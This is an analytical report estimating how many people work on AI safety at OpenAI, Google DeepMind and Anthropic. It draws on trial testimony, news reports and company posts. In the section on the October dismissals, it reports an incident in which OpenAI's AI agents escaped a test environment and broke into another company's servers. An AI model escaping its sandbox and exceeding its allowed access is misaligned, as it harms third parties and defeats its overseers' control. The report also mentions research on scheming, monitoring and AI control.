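During the Musk trial in 2026, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness once did. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports his remark but not how much of the research had continued or how many people were doing it.

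## How many people work on safety at OpenAI now?

OpenAI had about 200 people working on safety in May 2026, including staff who work on the safety of its current products. The figure comes from the Musk trial, where Zico Kolter of OpenAI's board described the company's safety groups. It does not separate alignment research or AGI safety from the rest, and OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams since he testified.

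### The safety teams and their leaders

The eight "subteams and projects" that OpenAI listed for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 came under Johannes Heidecke's Safety Systems and Mia Glaese's Alignment, but OpenAI did not say which belonged to which. Besides Preparedness, the catastrophic-risk team, they are:

- mechanistic interpretability
- interpretability of the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers
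- automating alignment
- safety oversight and control
- dangerous capability evaluations
- alignment evaluations
- "faithfulness & anti-scheming", which presumably covers whether a model's written reasoning is honest and whether the model pursues hidden goals

These are all kinds of research or testing that the institute asked about. None is clearly product safety, although Kolter said in court that Safety Systems also works on guardrails. So the eight entries probably cover fewer than 200 staff.

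OpenAI also pointed the institute to its Alignment Blog, which it launched in December 2025 to share research in progress. The blog describes projects such as training agents to report their own misbehaviour and searching real-world use for unknown kinds of misalignment. This is good evidence that alignment research continued into 2026, but it doesn't show how many people worked on each project.

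The institute's list of leaders went out of date almost as soon as it was published. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, WIRED, 10 July 2026) reported that Heidecke had told staff that week that he was leaving. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. Chen told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

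Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) relays a report by The Information correctly, safety had already been reporting to Chen since the spring, while security reported to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Security staff would then be outside the safety organisation and left out of any count of it.

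Changing reporting lines can make it harder to tell who works on safety, even though it doesn't reduce staff. Chen told WIRED that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models. The more engineers split their time between the two, the more a headcount depends on their official teams.

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story but included a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

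The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain, whom it now calls "our head of safety". Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The Next Web found that nobody appeared to have lost a job, so the number of people working on safety probably didn't change.

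### Where the figure of 200 comes from

The figure was already circulating two months before Kolter testified. Mentat's digest of Olson's March 2026 column attributed roughly 200 of her total of 373 safety staff to OpenAI. The digest did not explain how she arrived at that number, and it noted that the column's figures were behind a paywall, so Mentat may have taken the OpenAI number from somewhere else.

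Kolter's testimony is a better source, because he is a named member of the board and was speaking in court. Lopatto and Field (2026) covered the trial live for The Verge, and their post about his evidence has the headline "About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI." The text under the headline doesn't repeat the number, but it is entirely about his testimony, so the number almost certainly came from him. According to the copy of the post in The Verge Today, he described these groups:

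- Safety Systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- Preparedness, which deals with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework
- Alignment, which helps train models to "align with human values"
- model policy, which develops the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave
- other teams that focus on investigations

If the 200 people are the combined staff of these groups, the figure covers work ranging from alignment research to product safety. Model policy is hard to classify because writing rules for the model is partly product safety and partly governance. The post does not explain what the investigations teams investigate, but it is probably misuse by customers. Kolter's list leaves out the people who protect OpenAI's systems from theft and those who deal with lawmakers.

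Kolter is better placed than most outsiders to know the headcount because, as a board member, he can ask management for it. But he does not run the teams, and managers may have prepared his number for him. OpenAI also stood to gain from a large number at a trial in which a former employee had testified about the safety teams it closed. Inventing a number would have been risky in court, but using a broad definition of safety work would have been much less so.

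Mentat's figure and Kolter's may not be independent. If OpenAI's press office gave Olson the number in March and its managers gave Kolter the same number in May, the match shows only that the company was consistent. If Olson counted staff herself, for example from professional profiles, the two figures would confirm each other.

Neither figure is likely to include everyone who does some safety work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it responds to safety incidents through on-call rotations across several functions and coordinates research, engineering, legal, communications and other staff. Most of these people presumably aren't on safety teams, so a count of those teams leaves them out.

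Some safety work has also moved outside the company. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that emerged from the company's restructuring, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least the first $1 billion within a year. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the foundation to lead the resilience work, which includes support for independent testing and safety research. People the foundation funds may do work that would count as safety at OpenAI, but they would not appear in the company's headcount.

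### The Mission Alignment team

The purpose of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, according to Platformer, was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, though the team was easy to mistake for OpenAI's alignment researchers. Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the new team. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in the preceding weeks and transferred its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

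An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the approximate size in TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, putting the rest of the team at "six or seven people". If that excludes Achiam, the team had seven or eight members. Platformer's count of seven would fit if it included him.

The TechCrunch article in places calls the group "the Alignment team" and describes its work by quoting a job advertisement for OpenAI's Alignment team, a separate team that researches how to make AI follow human intent. That separate team did not close in February. OpenAI listed Glaese as the team's leader in its answer to the Future of Life Institute months later, and Kolter described the team in May. A reader who confused the two might conclude that OpenAI had ended its alignment research, when it had moved about seven people whose main job was to promote the company's mission.

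Under a narrow definition of safety work, the change may not have affected safety headcount, because promoting a mission is not technical research. Under the widest definition, which includes governance, OpenAI would have lost up to eight safety staff if they all moved to unrelated work, and none if they all joined other safety teams. Platformer does not say which teams they joined.

### The departures of 2026

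OpenAI lost several senior safety people in the summer. Achiam told colleagues in July that he was leaving after nine years of safety research, in the same week as Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and that the exit of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, became public in August.

On 1 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and says at least two worked on safety and alignment. All three had written publicly about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks, and Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%.

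OpenAI's explanation to CBS News was that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). According to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), the company also accused them of breaking the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

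The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) summarises. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

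OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had shared. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule to remove critics.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems that appear "guarantees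 periodic failures". He wrote that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. In an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he repeated that the culture was broken. OpenAI responded that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

These four departures are very weak evidence of how many safety staff OpenAI has. They are 2% of 200 people, or 4% with the four from the summer, if Kolter's count included everyone on the list. It may not have included Achiam and Bakalar, since neither "chief futurist" nor "head of ethics" clearly belongs to any of the groups he described. Robinson would probably be left out of a count of researchers but included in a count of everyone who works on launch safety.

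The percentage could be much larger within a narrower group. If OpenAI had 30 AGI safety researchers and all three of the people it dismissed were among them, it lost 10% of the group in a day. If it had 100, it lost 3%. New hires could also have outnumbered the people who left. The press seldom reports that an engineer has joined a safety team, so a list of departures compiled from news stories will nearly always make a team appear to be shrinking.

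The departures are better evidence about OpenAI's leadership and culture than about its headcount. By mid-October the company had lost its head of safety systems and the person who ran its launch safety reports, but it could fill both posts without changing the total. The dismissals may also make the total harder to learn. Korbak had written in September that he was happy to be allowed to criticise OpenAI in public. His dismissal would give colleagues more reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders, including the size of their teams.

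### The best figure for each boundary

Only one boundary has a 2026 figure with a reasonably good source. The table's range of 175 to 225 allows for rounding in "about 200" but not for the possibility that Kolter was wrong.

| Boundary | Best-supported figure | Date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | None | – | OpenAI has named the team and its leader in its survey answers, but not its size |
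| AGI safety | None | – | Kokotajlo's "about 16" dates from August 2024 and leaves out new hires |
| Frontier safety | None | – | OpenAI lists Preparedness and evaluation work without staff numbers |
| Product safety and all the rows above | 175–225 people | May 2026 | Kolter's testimony; probably includes model policy and investigations |
| Security, policy and governance, and all the rows above | More than 200 people, with no upper limit | May 2026 | Inferred from the groups missing from Kolter's list |

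The first three figures must each be below 200 if Kolter's number is right, because his groups include people who build guardrails and investigate problems. A company with this many lines of research could plausibly have several dozen AGI safety staff, but this is only a guess.

The total could have changed considerably since May. Mentat notes that, three days after Olson's column, news reports said OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If OpenAI carried out that plan and its safety teams grew at the same rate, it could have close to 400 safety staff by the end of the year. If it hired almost entirely for other work, the number could still be about 200.

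## How large are Google DeepMind's AGI safety teams?

Google DeepMind had between 30 and 50 people working on AGI alignment and frontier safety in August 2024, according to Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of that work. He has not given a newer figure in the hiring posts, research summary and long interview published since. The range excludes most product safety staff, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure of about 200.

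Shah's team published a summary of its research, which it reposted that October as *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). The summary gave the team's growth rate but not its size. A reader soon asked how large the two groups were, and Shah replied that it depended fairly significantly on how one drew the boundaries, but that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible".

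The top of that range is two-thirds higher than the bottom. Shah presumably knew nearly everyone involved, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from deciding whom to count. An outsider with less information is unlikely to make a more precise estimate.

### Whom the range covers

In 2024 the AGI Safety & Alignment team had two parts. AGI Alignment researched areas such as mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight. Frontier Safety developed Google's Frontier Safety Framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities. Shah led the team with Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr.

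Shah said his range left out people who worked on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness, which means making a model resist inputs designed to trick it. Many of them probably belonged to Gemini Safety, a separate team that did safety training for Google's current Gemini models. Gemini Safety and Shah's team were both part of a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Dragan, which also included a group that worked on aligning models with a plurality of values and viewpoints. A headcount of the whole organisation would therefore have been higher than Shah's, but Google DeepMind did not publish one.

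In the same discussion, a member of the AGI team wrote that there was no sharp division between the team's work and that of Gemini Safety, and that several of the team's own projects also tried out safety practices for current models. Shah did not say who accounted for the 20-person difference between the low and high ends of the range. Some may have been working on such projects, and others may have been engineers who maintained research tools, or governance staff.

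It is unclear, for example, whether the August 2024 range includes governance staff. Dafoe was one of the AGI team's four leaders, but he also had his own governance team. In Google DeepMind's hiring post of February 2025, Shah compared Google's spending on technical AGI safety with that of a large charitable funder. He counted only "the team of people motivated by AGI safety in particular", and excluded Dafoe's governance team and researchers working on robustness or on better training from human feedback. If he used the same rule in August 2024, the range excludes Dafoe's staff, but under a looser rule they could account for several of the 20.

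### How the team formed

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. By about May 2022 the team had at least two subteams, which DeepMind described in a joint hiring post. The Alignment team explored many small projects at once, looking for ways to keep an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment team took fewer ideas and tried to make them work on the largest models. In 2023 Shah led the Alignment team, Geoffrey Irving led the Scalable Alignment team, and Dafoe led a third relevant group, Strategy & Governance.

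The Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams later became the AGI Safety & Alignment team. TechCrunch reported that Google DeepMind formed the wider organisation from existing teams in February 2024 and would not say how many people it planned to hire. Dragan, who led it, split her time between the company and the University of California, Berkeley, so she counted as less than one full-time equivalent.

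Reorganisations like this one can enlarge a team without any new hiring. Frontier Safety's headcount would rise, but Google's would not, if a researcher who had tested models for dangerous capabilities in another group joined the team in 2024, or if a governance researcher moved across with Dafoe. Shah and colleagues did not say how much of the team's growth came from transfers.

### What the growth rates imply

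Shah and his co-authors say the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August. Dividing the August 2024 headcount by 1.37 gives the headcount at the end of 2023, and dividing that by 1.39 gives the headcount at the end of 2022. The table shows the results for the two ends and the midpoint of Shah's August 2024 range.

| Size in August 2024 | End of 2023 | End of 2022 | Net gain since end of 2022 |
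| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| 40 | 29 | 21 | 19 |
| 50 | 36 | 26 | 24 |

In every row, the team grew by about 90% in 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). Each row assumes one team boundary throughout, so the difference between 16 people in the first row and 50 in the last does not mean that the team tripled.

The gains are also net of departures, so the team may have hired more people than the table shows. Daniel Kokotajlo's count for OpenAI, by contrast, left out new hires.

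Shah said he had calculated the growth rates with "one specific but arbitrary way of drawing the boundaries", though he expected other ways to give similar results. He is probably right if the groups near the boundary grew about as fast as the core. But if a core of 30 had grown by 37% since December, from about 22, while the groups on the margin had stayed at 20 people, the wide group would have grown from 42 to 50, or only 19%.

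Shah did not say which boundary he used for the growth rates. Only one set of whole numbers ending between 30 and 50 comes close to matching both percentages: 23 people at the end of 2022, 32 a year later and 44 in August 2024. Growth from 32 to 44 is exactly 37.5%, so the set fits only if Shah rounded down. Counting part-time staff as fractions would allow many other answers, so this is weak evidence for the upper half of the range.

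As another check, Shah guessed in the February 2025 post that OpenAI's safety team had been about the same size as Google DeepMind's before people started to leave OpenAI. Kokotajlo put OpenAI's AGI safety staff at about 30 when the departures began, probably around the beginning of 2024. The middle row of the table shows 29 people at Google DeepMind at the same time. The match is encouraging, but Fortune had published Kokotajlo's number six months before Shah's post, and Shah may have had it in mind.

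### Signs of the team's size since 2024

The February 2025 post gives no headcount but shows that the team wanted to grow. Shah called people "by far our biggest resource bottleneck" and estimated that a given percentage increase in staff would be worth about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power. He limited this estimate to increases of less than 25%, or fewer than ten people for a team of 40, because an extra person could do more harm than good if a team grew too fast. The team had just grown by 37% in less than eight months, so Shah may not have wanted to repeat that pace.

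He also wrote that Anthropic "likely" had a substantially larger safety team, though he was guessing at a competitor's staffing. Insiders don't seem to have good numbers for their own company either. One replied in the comments under Google DeepMind's post that there was more research on capabilities than on AGI safety, but that they could not easily find out the ratio.

The team added at least one new group in 2025, an Applied Interpretability subteam meant to make models in production safer by using what happens inside them. While forming the subteam, Google DeepMind advertised outside the company for researchers and engineers to join it.

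Two outside sources from 2025 are roughly consistent with Shah's range. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that Google DeepMind has 30 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff. A commenter on it thought the safety team had more than 40 people by then, but did not explain why.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the long 2025 paper setting out the company's plans, has about 30 authors. This is at the bottom of the range, but it is only a rough check. Because the plan was company-wide, some authors probably worked outside Shah's team, and some team members, especially engineers, probably did not help write it. If five authors were outsiders and 20 team members were not authors, the team had about 45 people.

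Counting authors across all the team's papers would be even less reliable. Shah reported in February 2025 that about ten team members had supervised some 50 external researchers over the previous year, producing around 25 papers. Those researchers did not work for Google, and they may have outnumbered the team.

Shah gave his longest public account of the team in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. The interviewer, Wiblin, dates the recording to 4 December 2025. Shah was by then head of AGI safety and alignment, but he did not mention the team's size. He said it was hiring "quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI" and had a couple of roles open. He also expected to make fewer open calls for applicants, because applications written with AI had made screening so laborious. If so, public job adverts will become a less useful guide to the team's growth.

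Recruitment seems to have picked up by the following summer. Farquhar and Shah (2026) announced in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team had multiple roles open across all its research areas. They did not say how many roles there were or how many people were already on the team.

The team is therefore probably larger than it was in August 2024, but how much larger is unknown. If it had 40 people then, it would have had about 48 in July 2026 at 10% annual growth, or about 61 at 25%. With a starting size of 30 to 50, the same growth rates give a range of 36 to 77. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, and a wave of departures could have left the team no larger than before.

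### Frontier safety across Google

Even a new headcount of the team would be hard to compare with Shah's range, because frontier safety is no longer mainly one team's work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team did much of the relevant work when the company published the first version of its safety framework in 2024. Two years later, the work was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". They gave no headcount for their own team or the others.

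The work spread because, as Shah and Farquhar describe it, it needs people from many teams. To assess a new Gemini model, the AGI team tests whether the model could evade monitoring, while partner teams have developed the evaluations for harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. Precautions involve still more people. One precaution uses probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Shah and Farquhar say that installing probes in a public product was complicated because it affected many parts of Google's infrastructure. The engineers who made those changes were doing frontier safety work while the job lasted, but most of them presumably didn't become safety staff.

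The old boundary can now mean either the AGI Safety & Alignment team or the work that team did in 2024, whoever does it today. The two were nearly the same when Shah gave his range.

Suppose the team had 40 members in 2024 and did all of Google's frontier safety work. Suppose also that by 2026 it has 50 members, and 100 people elsewhere at Google each spend one day a week on this work. The team has grown by 25%, while the number of people doing the work has risen by 275%, from 40 to 150, and the labour has risen by 75%, from 40 FTE to 70. The primary-team rule would leave out all 100 people who work outside the team.

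Work on AI control has also moved beyond the team. In the December 2025 interview, Shah said that Google DeepMind's security team was recruiting engineers for this work, who would collaborate closely with his team but not belong to it. He expected control to be the main argument, in the medium term, that Gemini would not cause harm by escaping human control. Google DeepMind's July 2026 hiring post said that safety would depend on control measures in the near future. Any count of the AGI safety team may therefore leave out some of the people most important to AGI safety at the company.

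The AGI team now works more with current products. Shah and Farquhar wrote that it used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team changed its mind partly because near-future Gemini models might carry out AI research. A newer area, Deep Alignment, works with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production.

This makes it harder to separate AGI safety from product safety by looking at what people do. Google DeepMind's July 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, describes sub-teams that make future Gemini models "more thoroughly aligned". *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, another of the company's 2026 adverts, is for someone to make Gemini models "deeply safe and aligned". Shah's 2024 rule would probably include the first job and exclude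 the second, although the two people might run similar experiments day to day.

Managers can also move between safety and other teams. Dragan began as head of safety, but by December 2025 she was co-leading post-training for Gemini, though Shah still took his concerns about a launch to her. Under the primary-team rule, she would probably be counted with Gemini.

### Responsibility staff who changed divisions

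Counting a wider range of teams would not produce a more stable number, because Google has moved whole teams into and out of DeepMind. In April 2024, it moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models (Robson, 2024, *Google merges DeepMind and Research teams in latest AI push*). That would have raised a broad count of DeepMind's safety staff without Google hiring anyone.

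In 2026 Google decided to move an "AI responsibility" team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that members of the team feared losing independence and access to the people developing Gemini. Some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes and said that many teams across the company worked on AI safety and responsibility.

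0dev's *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* gives the only figure for this team, 90 members. It is an anonymous summary that may have copied the figure from a news report. If the figure is right, the team was about twice the size of Shah's in 2024. Moving it would lower a broad count for DeepMind by 90 without changing a broad count for Google. The move would probably not affect Shah's range, since he was counting people who worked on AGI alignment and frontier safety.

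## What share of Anthropic's staff works on safety, and can outsiders check it?

Anthropic has not published the number or share of its employees who work on safety. Outsiders' estimates range from 15% to 30%, but no statement by the company or its staff appears to support them. These estimates are plausible if "safety" includes product safety, security and policy, but almost certainly too high if it means only AGI safety.

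Anthropic's total headcount is better known than its safety headcount. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put the total at more than 5,000 in late November 2026, so each percentage point is about 50 people.

### What Anthropic and its staff have said

Anthropic's survey answers to the Future of Life Institute list four safety groups but not their sizes. Remarks by and about its staff do not give headcounts either. Nolan writes that the company had an AI safety team before it had a product, but does not say how many people were on it. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2026, complained that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). His complaint is evidence of a distinct safety team but does not indicate how large it was.

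The closest thing to an informed estimate is a guess by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a competitor, that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than his own team of 30 to 50. If he was right, Anthropic probably had more than 50 AGI safety staff by early 2025. But he may have used different criteria for who counted as safety staff at Anthropic than at Google.

Anthropic has also grown so fast that an old figure would be of little use today. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that its staff had risen from 85 to 300 since the start of the year. That year was almost certainly 2023, because he gives OpenAI's staff as 770, its size that November. Anthropic's workforce has since grown more than sixteenfold, in about three years. If 60 of the 300, or a fifth, had worked on safety, Anthropic would need about 1,000 safety staff today to keep the same share.

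Counting everyone who joined because they were worried about AI would give yet another answer. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so a majority of the company might once have qualified, though some of them presumably trained models or ran the business. Shah used a similar rule for Google, and it works at a company where such people mostly sit on one team. At Anthropic it would include many people whose jobs have little to do with safety research.

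### The teams that do safety work

Anthropic's *Research* page describes five research teams and also mentions Policy and Safeguards. The table shows where each research team and Safeguards would fall under the commonly used boundaries. Anthropic has not published the size of any of these groups.

| Team | Its work | Narrowest boundary that includes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Understanding the risks of AI models and keeping future ones helpful, honest and harmless | Alignment research |
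| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside language models | Alignment research |
| Frontier Red Team | Analysing what the most capable models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems | Frontier safety |
| Safeguards | Preventing misuse of Anthropic's products | Product safety |
| Societal Impacts | Studying how people use AI in the real world | Product safety or governance, depending on the project |
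| Economic Research | Studying how AI changes work, productivity and economic opportunity | None, unless governance includes economics |

Societal Impacts is the hardest team to classify. Anthropic calls it a technical research team, which would fit the Future of Life Institute's question, but studying how people use chatbots is not one of the six topics on the institute's form. Anthropic did not name the team in its survey answers, though the "and more" at the end of its list may have been meant to cover it.

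Even the alignment team is hard to assign to a single row, because part of its purpose is to keep models helpful, and customers also pay for helpfulness. An outsider would need to know what individual members work on to separate research on severe risks from product improvements, and Anthropic may not keep records that show this.

### Does training the model count as safety work?

The share of staff working on safety matters more at Anthropic than at its rivals because the company describes its whole purpose in terms of safety. In its share prospectus, Anthropic states that its legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. On a page for job applicants, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it calls building reliable, trustworthy and secure systems "our collective responsibility". Taken literally, that would make everyone at Anthropic, including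 salespeople, safety staff.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) offers a more serious argument for a wide count. Anthropic argues that many of the worst problems may arise only in systems with nearly human-level abilities, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore need access to the most capable models, which requires an organisation that can build them and still prioritise safety. On this view, an engineer who trains Claude, Anthropic's main model, is making what the safety researchers study, and could be counted with them, as a biology laboratory might count the technicians who grow its cell cultures as research staff.

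The argument fitted Anthropic's early history quite well. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Much of the training team's output then went to researchers inside the company. Today the same kind of work also serves a large commercial business, so it is much harder to say how much of an engineer's week supports safety research.

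Anthropic's view of the risks also supports counting people who don't work on models as safety staff. In 2023 the company said the two main dangers were that AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with people's interests, and that rapid progress might disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between countries. It added that if alignment turned out to be easy, it might focus more on helping policymakers with the second danger. By this view, economists who measure job losses and staff who brief governments would be working on a risk that the company considers potentially catastrophic.

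Engineers who work on products can also contribute to safety research without belonging to a research team. According to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company applies its safety research to products and feeds what it learns back into the research. For example, an engineer might notice that users have found a way around a safeguard and tell the alignment team.

The best evidence for a narrower count also comes from *Core views on AI safety*, where Anthropic sorts its own research into three kinds:

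- Capabilities research makes AI better at tasks in general, or makes training more efficient.
- Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless.
- Alignment science tests whether models really are aligned and how well the training methods work.

Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. So the company thought this work could add to the danger if others had it. A safety headcount that includes capabilities researchers would rise whenever Anthropic hired someone to make its models more powerful.

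A wide count also makes it impossible to compare companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, train the models their safety researchers study. If Anthropic's training staff count as safety staff for this reason, so do theirs, and all three companies end up with a share close to 100%. People who ask for the ratio usually want to know how each company divides its effort, and they couldn't learn that from these figures.

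The two sides' real disagreement is about the middle category. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method based on people's ratings, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often debated whether RLHF "really" was safety research, since it also makes money. Anthropic believed it was, because later safety methods depended on it, more honest models can help with alignment research, and a method that makes models both safer and more valuable gives other developers a reason to invest in safety.

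These are good reasons to think that the method has helped safety, but weaker reasons to count everyone who uses it today as safety staff. A company that cared only about revenue would still pay people to train its chatbot to follow instructions and avoid offending customers. Including these people can change the count substantially. By Jan Leike's estimates for OpenAI in 2023, the people aligning its then-current models probably outnumbered his own team by more than five to one. Any count that includes this group at Anthropic has to include it at OpenAI too.

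Anthropic's categories also leave some cases unclear. The company lists automated red-teaming under alignment capabilities and red-teaming in general under alignment science, and it places some of its honesty work on the border between the two. Someone who built a tool to attack models automatically could reasonably be counted in either category.

The narrow count is clearly better for comparing companies because the useful work it leaves out is of the same kind at each one. The wide count is more informative about Anthropic alone, if it excludes capabilities research and someone publishes the size of each team. Without team sizes, a reader who sees a total of 800 can't tell whether it is mostly alignment researchers or people who review suspicious accounts.

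Even the broadest headcount would leave out some of Anthropic's safety oversight, because the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are independent and not employees. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to include experts in AI safety. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, which may affect how carefully the company behaves.

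### The percentages in circulation

One page of a wiki estimates that 15–25% of Anthropic's employees work on safety, and another page of the same wiki estimates that 20–30% of its technical staff do. Neither range appears to rest on a statement from Anthropic, a team lead or a former employee. They may be reasonable guesses, but sources that repeat them don't independently confirm them.

Whether the two ranges agree depends on how many of Anthropic's employees are technical and who counts as safety staff. If all safety staff are technical, the low ends match when 75% of employees are technical (15 ÷ 20), and the high ends match when 83% are (25 ÷ 30). If only half of employees are technical, 20–30% of technical staff is 10–15% of everyone, which overlaps the other range only at 15%. Counting policy staff and other non-technical employees as safety staff would bring the ranges closer together,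 but the two percentages would then be based on different definitions of safety staff.

Converting a percentage into a number of people also requires a date, because the staff total changes over time. The table applies the all-staff range to the three known totals.

| Date | All staff | 15% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 13 | 21 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 45 | 75 |
| November 2026 | More than 5,000 | More than 750 | More than 1,250 |

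The first two rows are easy to believe for a company that had hired most of its early staff from the AI safety community. The last row would mean Anthropic had at least twice as many safety staff as the roughly 373 that Parmy Olson had estimated eight months earlier for four developers combined.

Olson estimated that 373 people worked on AI safety at the four developers, and Mentat's digest of the column places about 200 of them at OpenAI. That leaves about 173 for the other three. If Anthropic, which the headline names, is one of those three, it had at most about 173 safety staff by Olson's count.

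If those 173 people were 15% of Anthropic, the company would have had about 1,150 employees in March 2026 and would have had to grow more than fourfold by November. That is very unlikely, so Olson and the wiki were probably counting different groups. Her phrase "safety-oriented roles" is vague, but it suggests people whose main job is safety, whereas a share of 15–25% would need a much wider definition. This check depends on Mentat's figure for OpenAI, whose origin is uncertain.

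Under the narrow definition, the share is probably below 10%. Ten per cent of Anthropic's current staff would be 500 people, nearly three times the highest number consistent with Olson's figures for March. The company has hired since then, and Olson may have missed some researchers, but together these seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Checking the claims against published papers

Outsiders can try to test these figures by listing everyone credited on a year's alignment and interpretability papers from Anthropic, then removing anyone who was not on its safety staff. They first have to decide which papers count. Ten recent publications on Anthropic's research page include one on how Canadians use Claude, one on whether AI can control a drone and one on agents in biology. Judging by the titles, only about three of the ten are clearly about alignment, interpretability or removing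 dangerous knowledge from models. A stricter reader might count only one, on a "global workspace" in language models.

The next step is to merge the author lists so that each person appears once. The result might resemble LLMpeople's *Anthropic*, a page in an anonymous online directory that lists 134 Anthropic researchers, apparently taken from the author lists of technical reports. Amanda Askell appears on seven of the reports, Deep Ganguli on six, Saurav Kadavath on four, and Ryan Greenblatt and Liane Lovitt on two each. Adding up names paper by paper would count these five people as 21.

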